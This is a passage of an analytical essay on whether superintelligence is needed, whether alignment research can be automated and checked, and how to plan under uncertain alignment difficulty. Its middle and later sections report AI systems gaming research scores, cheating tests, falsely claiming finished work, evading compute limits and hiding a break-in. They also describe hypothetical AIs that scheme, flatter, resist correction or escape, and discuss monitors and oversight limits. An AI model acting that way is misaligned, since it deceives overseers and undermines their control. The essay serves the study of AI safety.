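The model makes waiting look more harmful than it is. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75% of the world's population, less than a third of the 2.5% used in the model. Bostrom also spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. If the same calculation uses the real death rate, which rises slowly as today's population ages, the best wait in the first example is about ten years instead of eight months. The model also assumes that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds, although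 Bostrom expects clinical trials to slow any medical breakthroughs from AI that falls just short of AGI.

Counting future generations changes the answer even more. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considers the survival of humanity as a whole and finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year and that safety research again cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year. If nothing matters except humanity's long-term survival, people should wait until the AI risk falls to about 1%, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20%.

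In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that most people would never accept anything like a 20% chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent before anyone takes such a risk, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader added that, by the paper's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

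Bostrom replied that he considers this possibly part of the right moral view, but not all of it, and he wrote in the paper that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. He is right that the deaths matter, and a policy that ignored them would be as one-sided as his model. But his thresholds apply only if a superintelligence would cure ageing, and they don't measure how large the risk is.

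### Whether people who need help can build the helper

In the argument from need, the reasons for believing the first premise are often also reasons for doubting the third. Ageing may seem too hard for people to solve because the body is enormously complicated, nobody designed it, and experiments on it are slow and dangerous. But nobody designed the trillion numbers in a large neural network either, and a failed experiment with a superintelligence might leave no chance to run another. Governments may seem unable to stop climate change because each gains by leaving the emissions cuts to others. Competing AI companies have much the same problem.

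Muehlhauser and Bostrom reject keeping a dangerous AI locked away from the internet, because this would pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and the humans might lose. They would rather give the machine good values so that there is no contest. But people would have to get those values right using only human intelligence, which defenders of the safety claim think people can't do.

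The argument therefore works only if people can align a superintelligence but cannot solve their other problems without one.

A defender can reply that this range may be wide, because problems are hard in different ways. Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but engineers can build a calculator that does. Neural networks are also much easier to experiment on than bodies. A researcher can copy a network, restore an earlier version, change a single number and run a thousand tests overnight, whereas a laboratory mouse takes two or three years to grow old. Building superintelligence carefully also depends on only a handful of companies, whereas cutting fossil fuel use depends on billions of people. However, an AI might behave better when researchers are watching, a problem doctors don't face with tumours.

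Building an aligned superintelligence may also be easier than solving all the problems it could solve. Suppose there are ten vital problems, and people have a 20% chance of solving each of them unaided. They will solve two on average, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance that they solve all ten is about one in ten million. Now suppose they have a 30% chance of building an aligned superintelligence that would solve all ten. The attempt will probably fail, but on average it will solve three problems instead of two.

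This is the best answer to the tension, and it shows that the argument from need is coherent. But it leaves out what happens after a failure. When a drug for Alzheimer's disease doesn't work, patients are usually no worse off and researchers can try another. In the example, people have a 70% chance of failing to align the superintelligence, and they might then lose everything they already had, along with the solutions to the two problems they would have solved.

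In a report, Forethought considers a stronger conclusion, that people should work only on alignment now and leave everything else to the aligned superintelligence. Forethought accepts this for many problems but not all. For example, a group that used AI to seize power before superintelligence arrived might not ask the superintelligence to give that power back.

### What the unsolved problems lack

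A problem can stay unsolved for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots. In a 2024 essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he suggests asking how much being smarter helps with each task and what else limits progress. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* lists the five limits he names: experiments take time, data may not exist, some systems are too complex to predict, people may resist or have to stay involved, and the laws of physics are fixed.

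In an extract that Brothers Judd reposts, Amodei writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", but he can still think of hundreds of scientific and social problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster. His question gets quite different answers when applied to the problems in the first premise.

| Problem | What people mostly lack | What a superintelligence might add |
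|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Knowledge, and years of trials | A great deal in finding treatments, less in testing them |
| Tuberculosis | Money, clinics and political will | Little to existing cures, perhaps a better vaccine |
| Asteroid impacts | Telescopes and early warning | Little |
| Climate change | Agreement on who pays | Cheaper clean energy |
| War between major powers | Trust, and ways to check promises | Possibly a lot, if both sides trusted its advice |

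Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, although standard drugs cure most cases. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, so people already have a basic method of deflecting an asteroid if they find it early enough. Even ageing research is held back partly by a lack of money. In 2015 researchers proposed to test whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays the diseases of old age. Metformin may well not work, but testing it doesn't require a superintelligence. The researchers planned to follow about 3,000 people for six years, and they struggled for years to fund the trial, partly because no company could make much profit from an old drug.

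The second premise is hardest to defend for coordination problems. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter from 2025, argues that problems such as climate change persist because solving them would require many people to act against their short-term interests. It doubts that a superintelligence could solve them, because there may be no solution that works, is morally acceptable to everyone, and arrives in time. The chapter therefore rejects the proposal to accept higher emissions now, from the data centres that train AI, in the hope that a superintelligence will fix the climate later.

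This is a good reason not to gamble on the climate, but intelligence can help with coordination more than it implies. An inventor can sometimes remove a conflict of interest without persuading anyone to be less selfish. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s, and many people who cared nothing about the climate then bought them to save money. A superintelligence might find many more inventions like that, but it would help much less where people want incompatible things, such as the same piece of land.

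The same chapter argues that solving our hardest problems would itself make the machine dangerous. Following Dennett, it holds that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy. To find what people have missed, a superintelligence would have to be free to set goals, gather information and explore new strategies, and it could choose goals that are bad for people. If this is right, the second premise undermines the third. But AlphaZero discovered strategies that no person had taught it while its goal of winning stayed fixed, so a machine can find unfamiliar solutions without choosing its own ultimate aims. The argument is more convincing for a machine that has to negotiate treaties or run an economy, because nobody could write down the rules for those tasks.

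### Whether narrower AI would be enough

Even if some problems require more intelligence than people have, solving them may not require superintelligence. Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI". He thinks the main danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A system that lacks at least one of these could still be extremely capable. It might excel at designing drugs but be unable to do anything else, or have broad knowledge but act only when a person tells it to. He would make developers who combine all three strictly liable for any harm and protect those who build more limited systems from that liability.

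Aguirre thinks such tools could transform medicine, science and education, and help people govern themselves better. He is open to building stronger systems later, but wants humanity to make that decision together, after it has learned how to build and govern them safely.

Specialised AI systems already do useful work in medical research. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind described in Nature in January 2026, reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one of them would affect the activity of genes. It matched or beat the best earlier programs on nearly all of 26 tests. Its predictions help researchers work out which of a patient's many mutations might be causing a disease. The system can't hold a conversation or seize power. In a 2025 trial of 71 people with a fatal lung disease, a drug that specialised AI had helped to discover appeared to improve breathing, but the trial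 was too small to show that the drug is reliably effective.

In an online discussion of what superintelligence is for, one participant suggested that defeating ageing might not take an AI much more sophisticated than AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. That seems optimistic. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures already worked out in laboratories, and researchers could check its predictions against newly determined structures. Nobody has a similar collection of successful treatments for ageing. Another participant thought that AI of roughly human ability, together with improved crops and robotic farms, could feed everyone.

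Mathematical work in 2026 supports Aguirre's position in part but also complicates it. In 2014, Muehlhauser and Bostrom used proving the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a goal for which a superintelligence might seize the resources that people depend on. In 2026, Alpöge produced a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis with Claude, which was not a superintelligence and did not seize any resources. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had told a German newspaper that year that AI would start to feel like superintelligence to him if it made discoveries people could not make on their own. By that loose standard, people may already have what they need for some scientific problems, without a machine that surpasses them at nearly everything.

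But general-purpose language models, not narrow tools, produced most of that year's famous proofs. Alpöge chose the problem and guided Claude, so Claude had fairly little autonomy, but OpenAI's model attempted thousands of problems, mostly from a single prompt each. Companies save money when an AI needs less guidance, so they have a strong incentive to add autonomy, the third of Aguirre's ingredients, to systems that already have much of the other two. Narrower AI may be enough for many of the problems in the first premise, but only strong rules would make companies settle for it.

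### Dangers that people cannot detect

Defenders of superintelligence reply that, apart from problems like ageing and climate change, humanity may face threats that no human-level mind would notice in time. They argue that only a stronger mind could protect people from these threats, because people wouldn't know to ask a question-answering tool about them.

This is possible, but the past gives some idea of how large such dangers are. If natural causes had given our species a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, it would have had only about a one in ten trillion chance of lasting 300,000 years. Only survivors can make that calculation, which weakens it, but other mammal species also tend to last roughly a million years. Hidden natural dangers are therefore probably not urgent.

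Dangers from new technology are different because people have no long record of surviving them. A superintelligence might see that some harmless-looking experiment could start a pandemic. But it would also invent technologies far faster than people do, and some would be dangerous. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that intelligence may prevent extinction by deflecting asteroids or curing diseases, but has also created the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A misaligned superintelligence could itself be a danger that people fail to detect since, as Haggstrom notes, it might hide its aims or even how intelligent it is. The reply therefore gives people a reason to want an aligned superintelligence eventually, but not to build one before they can tell whether it is aligned.

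### Whether anyone knows what people need

The retrospect argument applies to the first premise as well. If nobody can know how hard a problem is until somebody has solved it, nobody can yet know that curing ageing or cancer requires a superintelligence. An optimist who uses the argument to dismiss the safety claim therefore can't also say that curing ageing is beyond human ability.

Stomach ulcers show how people can overestimate what it will take to cure a disease. For decades most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and excess acid, and many patients took medicine for years or had part of the stomach removed. In 1982 the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren grew a bacterium from patients' stomachs that turned out to cause most ulcers, and a short course of antibiotics now usually cures them. Ageing almost certainly has no single cause like this, but some of the diseases on the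 optimists' list might.

How hard it is to slow ageing also matters within Bostrom's own model. He notes that if people became confident that other research would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence with less risk of dying than they would face today by waiting ten. Progress on ageing would therefore save lives directly and make it less dangerous to delay superintelligence for the sake of safety.

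People can test the first premise by trying to solve these problems with the tools they have. If they fail, they can still build a superintelligence later, whereas they may be unable to undo a failed attempt to build one. However, about 62 million people die each year in the meantime. Bostrom points out that the old, the ill and the poor have the most to gain from early success and are the least able to wait.

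## Whether people can check a safety solution they could not have found

The argument from need can also be applied to alignment. If making a superintelligence safe is too hard for people, perhaps AI could do the research and people would only have to judge the results. Supporters and critics of the safety claim mainly disagree about this proposal. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable in principle, but that people today couldn't tell a working solution from a broken one. Jan Leike of Anthropic is more hopeful. In 2023 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one for many tasks, including alignment research.

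If Leike is right, people can hand alignment research to AI, even research they could never have done themselves. Otherwise, AI will give them a huge number of proposals, and they will have no way to tell which ones work.

### Finding factors and multiplying them

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

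Cole reportedly said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Someone who tried every prime number in turn would have to rule out more than ten million before reaching the first factor. But anyone who can do long multiplication can check his answer in under an hour, without knowing how he found it or having any reason to trust him.

Checking an answer is not always easier than finding it. To check that a chess move is the best one available, for example, a player has to consider the opponent's replies, her own answers to those replies, and so on, which is much the same work as finding the move.

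A single recorded failure can prove that an AI system is unsafe, so that claim resembles Cole's. The claim that a system is safe covers every situation the system will ever meet, which makes it more like the claim about the chess move.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematicians can prove claims about infinitely many cases, and a computer can check their proofs. A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even:

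1. If *a* and *b* are even, there are whole numbers *m* and *n* such that *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*.
2. So *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*).
3. Since *m* + *n* is a whole number, *a* + *b* is even.

To use the proof checker Lean, a mathematician writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program at the core of Lean then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. If she had written 2(*m* × *n*) in the second step, Lean would have rejected the proof. Checking works the same way for a proof with millions of steps, so mathematicians could know that Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct before they understood it.

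People still have to make sure that the theorem states what they care about. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a theorem that involves subtraction may not mean what it seems to. A theorem can also be true for a useless reason. "Every AI system that meets these ten conditions is honest" would be true if no system could meet all ten.

Even a sensible theorem can leave out something important. In 2005 researchers published a proof that a device and a Wi-Fi network could securely agree on an encryption key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that attackers could read some of the traffic anyway. The proof was correct, and the attackers never learned the key. They exploited a flaw in how devices installed the key, which the proof did not cover.

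Wi-Fi engineers knew how to define a secret key, but nobody has a formal definition of "does what its makers intend" that would cover a superintelligence acting in the real world. Without one, nobody can yet use the proof assistant Lean to check a proof that a superintelligence is aligned.

### The laboratories' case

Without such proofs, alignment researchers rely mostly on experiments and judgement. Automated alignment research uses AI systems to do the research meant to make later, stronger AI systems safe. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to use this approach to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* but couldn't see how the plan made the hard parts easier. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 after both leaders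 resigned.

Leike, who has continued this work at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people will be able to check an AI that does alignment research at roughly human level, because the research is in their own field and they can read what the AI does. He also argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI as good as they are could too. Defenders of the safety claim doubt that people could do it, at least in the time available. But thousands of fast AIs could do far more research in that time.

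Leike reports that by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would rather give up 10–25% of their staff than lose their AI tools. Leike admits that the team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, made little progress and doesn't really know why. But he thinks much of alignment research can go ahead because it produces measurable results. An AI with poor judgement about which ideas are promising could try many of them, then repeat the most interesting experiments several times.

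OpenAI is more guarded in *Research acceleration* (2026). It says it has built an automated "research intern" and hopes to have a full AI researcher, which could also work on alignment, by March 2028. But it says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself. People also still had to step in at least once in over half of the tasks its agents completed that would take a person four to eight hours.

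### Claude's alignment experiments

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude can do alignment research by itself. The task was to find ways for a weak AI model to teach a stronger one, much as people might have to teach a superintelligence. The teacher labels examples, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, and gets many of them wrong. The student then trains using those labels. The score is

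(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

where "best accuracy" is what the student achieves if it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 65%, and correct labels would have taken it to 80%, the score is 0.25.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, provides direct evidence that checking can be easier than finding, at least for some alignment research. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a total of 800 hours over five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying Claude's solutions than they would have needed to come up with them.

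But the researchers had chosen a problem that was unusually easy to check, because they had the correct labels. Even so, Claude gamed the score in ways none of them had predicted. On mathematics problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

Claude's best method also scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on new coding tasks. But when the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

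A second experiment was closer to everyday alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known faults to correct, such as flattering users or lying under pressure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained the model for about half an hour and checked its scores on several public tests. The agents could repeat this process for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

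Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to come up with ideas on seven of the faults. Claude's best method beat the best human idea every time, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours Claude, because each human idea got one attempt while Claude could pick the best of roughly 150. For lying, Claude's methods closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human ideas. But according to Anthropic, Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

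In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. So a weaker AI can already do a lot to align a stronger one when it has a score to improve.

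People had chosen the faults and the tests, though, and choosing them may be the hardest part. Chen and colleagues point out that an unknown or very rare fault has no test, so an AI researcher has nothing to work on. They did not check whether the improvements would survive much further training on other tasks. Some faults may also appear only when an AI works for days at a time, which would make trying hundreds of ideas impractical.

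The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had re-run the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but later models might not.

### From results to a safety assessment

Someone still has to decide what all these results show about the next model. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could go catastrophically wrong at this step. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

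In one hypothetical series of AI agents, Agent 0 helps people research how to align Agent 1, which then helps with Agent 2, and so on. Each round must produce an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate should be calibrated, so that if a company gives many agents a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred is scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the new agent, which joins the team that assesses its successor.

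Bowkis and colleagues worry that everyone involved in this research could be honest and still produce a convincing assessment that is wrong. They set aside the possibilities that an AI sabotages the research or that the team fails to find a solution and knows it.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can say exactly what makes it show one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", in which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

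One such task is deciding what a measurement shows. Researchers can test an AI's code by running it, but they can't safely test a possibly misaligned superintelligence by giving it the chance to cause a disaster. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results show about the superintelligence.

Another is combining evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new agent is scheming. An honest agent passes every study, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the agent passes ten independent studies, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

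Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and that every scheming agent would pass. A scheming agent then has about a 20% chance of passing all ten, so the probability that this one is scheming is about 17%. A hundred more studies based on the same theory would leave it at 17%. A team that treated the studies as independent would be far too confident, even if every paper were correct given its stated assumptions.

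Human researchers also face both problems, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make them worse. Training rewards work that people approve of. If an AI makes ten kinds of mistake and reviewers notice eight, training will tend to remove those eight and leave the other two. Reviewers will then find fewer mistakes and may conclude that the research has become reliable.

An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might give a test file a name that reveals the test to the model being tested. Copies of the same AI probably miss many of the same mistakes, so having one review another's work may not help much. A company could have another developer's model review the work, but that model will have learned from much of the same text. The AI might eventually offer arguments that no person can follow.

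AI models already misreport their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of trials. These cases were easy to catch because the researchers knew the tasks were impossible.

Scientists usually correct shared mistakes eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that an invisible substance called the aether carried light, but experiments and better theories led physicists to abandon the idea. But Bowkis and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, think alignment researchers may not get a second chance.

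They make a good case that automated research could fail in this way, but they don't estimate how likely that is. They also compare AI's research with the same kind of research done by people. If people working alone would be too slow, a company might still be safer with faulty help from AI than without it, provided it allowed for the faults.

### Ways to help the judge

One of the two main remedies Bowkis and colleagues discuss is to train AI on similar tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. For instance, an AI might become good at designing new honesty tests by learning to predict the results of existing ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI will only learn to predict the results of bad tests. Researchers also can't confirm that a skill has carried over to a harder task unless they can judge that task or have a good theory of how AI generalises.

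The other remedy, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which one is right. Researchers hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on non-experts. Across all experiments, they collected 507 human judgements on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the topic.

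Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy of Claude argued for one answer and people could question it, accuracy didn't improve. Groups whose members voted after a debate, with confident votes counting for more, did best and were right 65.3% of the time.

Debate clearly helped, but individual judges still got more than 40% of questions wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. The task was also far simpler than a safety assessment would be, because the questions had known answers and debaters could use no more than 100 words at a time.

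Debate did not reliably make AI judges more accurate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when AI judges benefit. In its experiments, one AI solved programming and logic puzzles, another criticised the answers, and a weaker one judged them. The critic helped in three of five groups of models, mainly by making the judge accept fewer wrong answers. In those three groups, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticisms instead of summarising them.

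Elasky and colleagues could measure this because a computer could mark the puzzles. Nobody can mark a real safety assessment that way. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate offers no good method for combining evidence that shares hidden assumptions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is also unsure how far such help can go. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he says it seems hard to help typical online crowd workers judge new research in string theory.

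Researchers can at least measure how well people check AI's work. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide errors in a set of papers and another team look for them with AI's help. They also suggest testing AI on completed research projects whose results it hasn't seen. Alternatively, an AI could condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to examine properly. The first two would show how often reviewers approve bad work, which neither side in this dispute knows.

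### Whether the AI researcher would already be dangerous

An AI clever enough to solve alignment might already be clever enough to deceive the people who asked for its help, or to take control from them. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this problem when they argue for augmenting human researchers rather than relying on AI to do the research. Automated alignment research therefore needs an AI that is capable enough to be useful but not yet too dangerous to use.

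Claude's experiments show that AI can do some useful alignment research before it can take over, but the hardest parts may require much more ability. An AI could also do serious harm without overpowering anyone, by doing research that was slightly worse than it looked.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), warns of a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned AI that helps train and test its successor could pass on its aims, and each generation would be more capable than the last.

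How much an AI's trustworthiness matters depends on the task. Cole's factors would be correct even if he were a habitual liar, and people can use a proof from an untrustworthy AI once they have checked the proof and what the theorem means. But to use a judgement about how much a set of experiments shows, they have to rely partly on whoever made it. Leike's answer for such work is that AI will improve gradually and that people will understand the first AIs that do research well enough to correct them. That is plausible for the first few generations, but people would have to trust later ones largely on their predecessors' assessments.

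### How much people actually check

Even easy checks take someone's time. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity as potentially harmful each week, and people read about 50 of them. They infer from the company's figures that people review about 0.0001% of its agents' activity, or less. Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the overall direction and decide which models to release.

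Reviewing a small sample can be enough if the monitors choose it well, but the monitors are AI systems too. Companies also have a strong reason not to add more human review, because each step that needs a person delays the rest of the work. According to Anthropic, Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for people.

The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) argues that institutions limit automated alignment research more than AI's intelligence does. It criticises forecasts that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If such a period came, reviewers would have very little time to judge more research than the field had ever produced.

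In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. If checking work took a tenth as long as doing it, the company would need 3,000 reviewers working around the clock to check everything, even if the agents were no faster than people. Otherwise it would have to slow the agents down, leave most of their work unchecked or let other AI systems check it.

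## How to plan when the difficulty is unknown

Companies and governments can't find out how hard alignment is before they choose a plan, because they are already carrying one out. Each claim about human ability supports a different plan, and a plan based on one claim can do harm if another is true.

If humans can't build superintelligent AI, nobody needs to prepare for it, and the effort should go to harms that AI already causes, such as fraud. People can also favour that priority without thinking superintelligence is impossible. In 2023, AI ethics researchers including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender criticised an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the strongest models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. They objected that it ignored present misuse and focused on hypothetical threats.

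People would have to be extremely sure of the building claim before they dropped other precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety programme would lower the chance of human extinction by five percentage points if people can build superintelligence, and that the same money and staff could save 100,000 lives by working on present harms. With 8 billion people alive, the safety programme would then save 400 million lives on average. It is the better choice unless the chance that people can build superintelligence is below 1 in 4,000, so a planner would have to be about 99.98% sure that they can't. If the programme lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, being 87.5% sure would be enough, but the arguments for the building claim don't justify even that. Some precautions are worth taking even if people can't build superintelligence. For example, AI agents have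 already broken into other organisations' computers, so companies need to monitor them.

If the safety claim is true, the plan is to halt the most advanced AI development until people can solve alignment, perhaps with the intelligence augmentation that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. On this view, better training methods could do harm by making dangerous systems look safe.

The institutions claim is a problem for every plan, especially a halt that governments and companies would have to keep up for decades. Someone who accepts the claim might work first on ways to verify and enforce agreements, or prefer a plan that needs only a few companies to behave well.

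If nobody knows how hard alignment is, we need a plan that works tolerably well in many different cases. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues for this approach. The best existing example it gives is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who consider four possible futures and what would have to go right in each. They prefer to build the means of halting AI development and then halt it. On the essay's reading, this option requires the fewest things to go right.

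### Scales of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios and a plan for each:

- **Optimistic:** existing methods are already largely enough. The main dangers are then misuse, automation and shifts in international power, and Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers with them.
- **Intermediate:** catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused research can prevent it. Anthropic would try to find safe ways to train powerful systems and get others to use them.
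- **Pessimistic:** people simply can't control a system that is broadly cleverer than they are. Anthropic would gather evidence that safety methods fail and sound the alarm, so that the world could prevent anyone from building such systems.

Anthropic didn't know which scenario was real, so it decided to work on both making AI safer and measuring how safe it is. Good measurements would be useful in every scenario, because they could show that a system is safe, that some risk remains or that the methods have failed. But Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that developers should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they aren't.

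A critical note on this document, *Anthropic*, objects that it never discusses incentives. Anthropic's founders, funders and employees all have strong reasons to speed up, and the company would also help decide which scenario it is in.

Anthropic's later position is less even-handed. According to GSMinfo's *Anthropic закликає пригальмувати гонку ШІ, але лише за умови глобальної домовленості*, the company said in June 2026 that the world should be able to slow or pause AI development, but only with international coordination and checks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, expects great benefits from it and believes that people can build it safely. He addresses the pessimistic scenario only in brackets, saying that the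 company would stop if it ever came to believe differently.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a 2023 essay by Sammy Martin, gives a finer scale. Each level adds a method that would be enough to align an AI capable of transforming the world.

| Levels | What would be enough | What planners should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Ordinary training without bad goals (1), careful feedback from people (2), or added feedback from AI (3) | Apply these methods carefully, and shift effort to misuse, economic disruption and geopolitics |
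| 4–7 | AI help in judging work that people can't judge alone (4), AI research on better oversight (5), reading a model's internal workings (6), or experiments on dangerous but contained systems (7) | Push this research hard, and give the leading projects time to finish it |
| 8–10 | A theory worked out in advance (8), a replacement for today's neural networks (9), or nothing at all (10) | Test the strongest systems to show that the danger is real, and build support for stopping |

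The scale has important boundaries at levels 3 and 7. Above level 3, the assumption is that an AI that gets perfect marks from human raters has probably learned to give them what they want to see. Above level 7, the assumption is that an AI's abilities jump so suddenly that earlier alignment methods stop working before anyone can respond.

*How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a 2024 follow-up, describes what people might observe at different levels of difficulty. At levels 1–3, an AI openly pursues a badly chosen goal. For example, one program built to automate research tried to get around limits on its computing power but made no attempt to hide it. At level 4 or 5, a hypothetical assistant is honest whenever people can check its answers. But when a user asks whether a new policy will raise the budget deficit, it gives the false answer the user would like, because nobody will find out for years.

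At level 6, a hypothetical factory scheduler produces excellent schedules while secretly looking for a way to take over more computers. It passes up small opportunities and waits until it is certain to succeed. An AI at level 7 also resists correction by deliberately making mistakes in other areas, so that training fixes those mistakes and leaves its real goal unchanged.

When the follow-up appeared, nobody had seen failures above level 3 except in deliberately constructed tests. The OpenAI agents that hid their break-in at Hugging Face arguably came closer to level 4, although investigators caught them.

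The two essays also explain why alignment researchers sometimes accuse one another of making things worse. Training on human feedback solves the problem at level 2, but at level 6 it would remove the visible signs of a bad goal, leave the goal in place and make the product more profitable. Chris Olah of Anthropic, whose earlier and simpler scale inspired this one, advised researchers to work just beyond what current methods can do. That is sensible if alignment is probably fairly easy, but someone who thinks level 8 or 9 is more likely might do better to start on theory now.

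### When easy is not easy enough

In January 2026 a writer on an online forum disputed Hubinger's view that developers would probably succeed if alignment were only as hard as building a steam engine. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot didn't build a steam vehicle until 1769. Cugnot's vehicle had no brakes, which no pump had needed, and it reportedly crashed into a wall. The writer asks readers to imagine designing that vehicle in 1765, when they know only about pumps and any mistake will kill them.

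People could fail to align a superintelligence in a similar way. Suppose a company successfully aligns a model that is almost dangerous, then trains a much stronger one. The company's alignment methods fail on the new model, though small changes would fix them. But the new model is capable enough to pass the tests that caught its predecessor's faults, and it escapes before anyone starts making those changes. A company might also know exactly how to align its model but skip the work to beat a rival.

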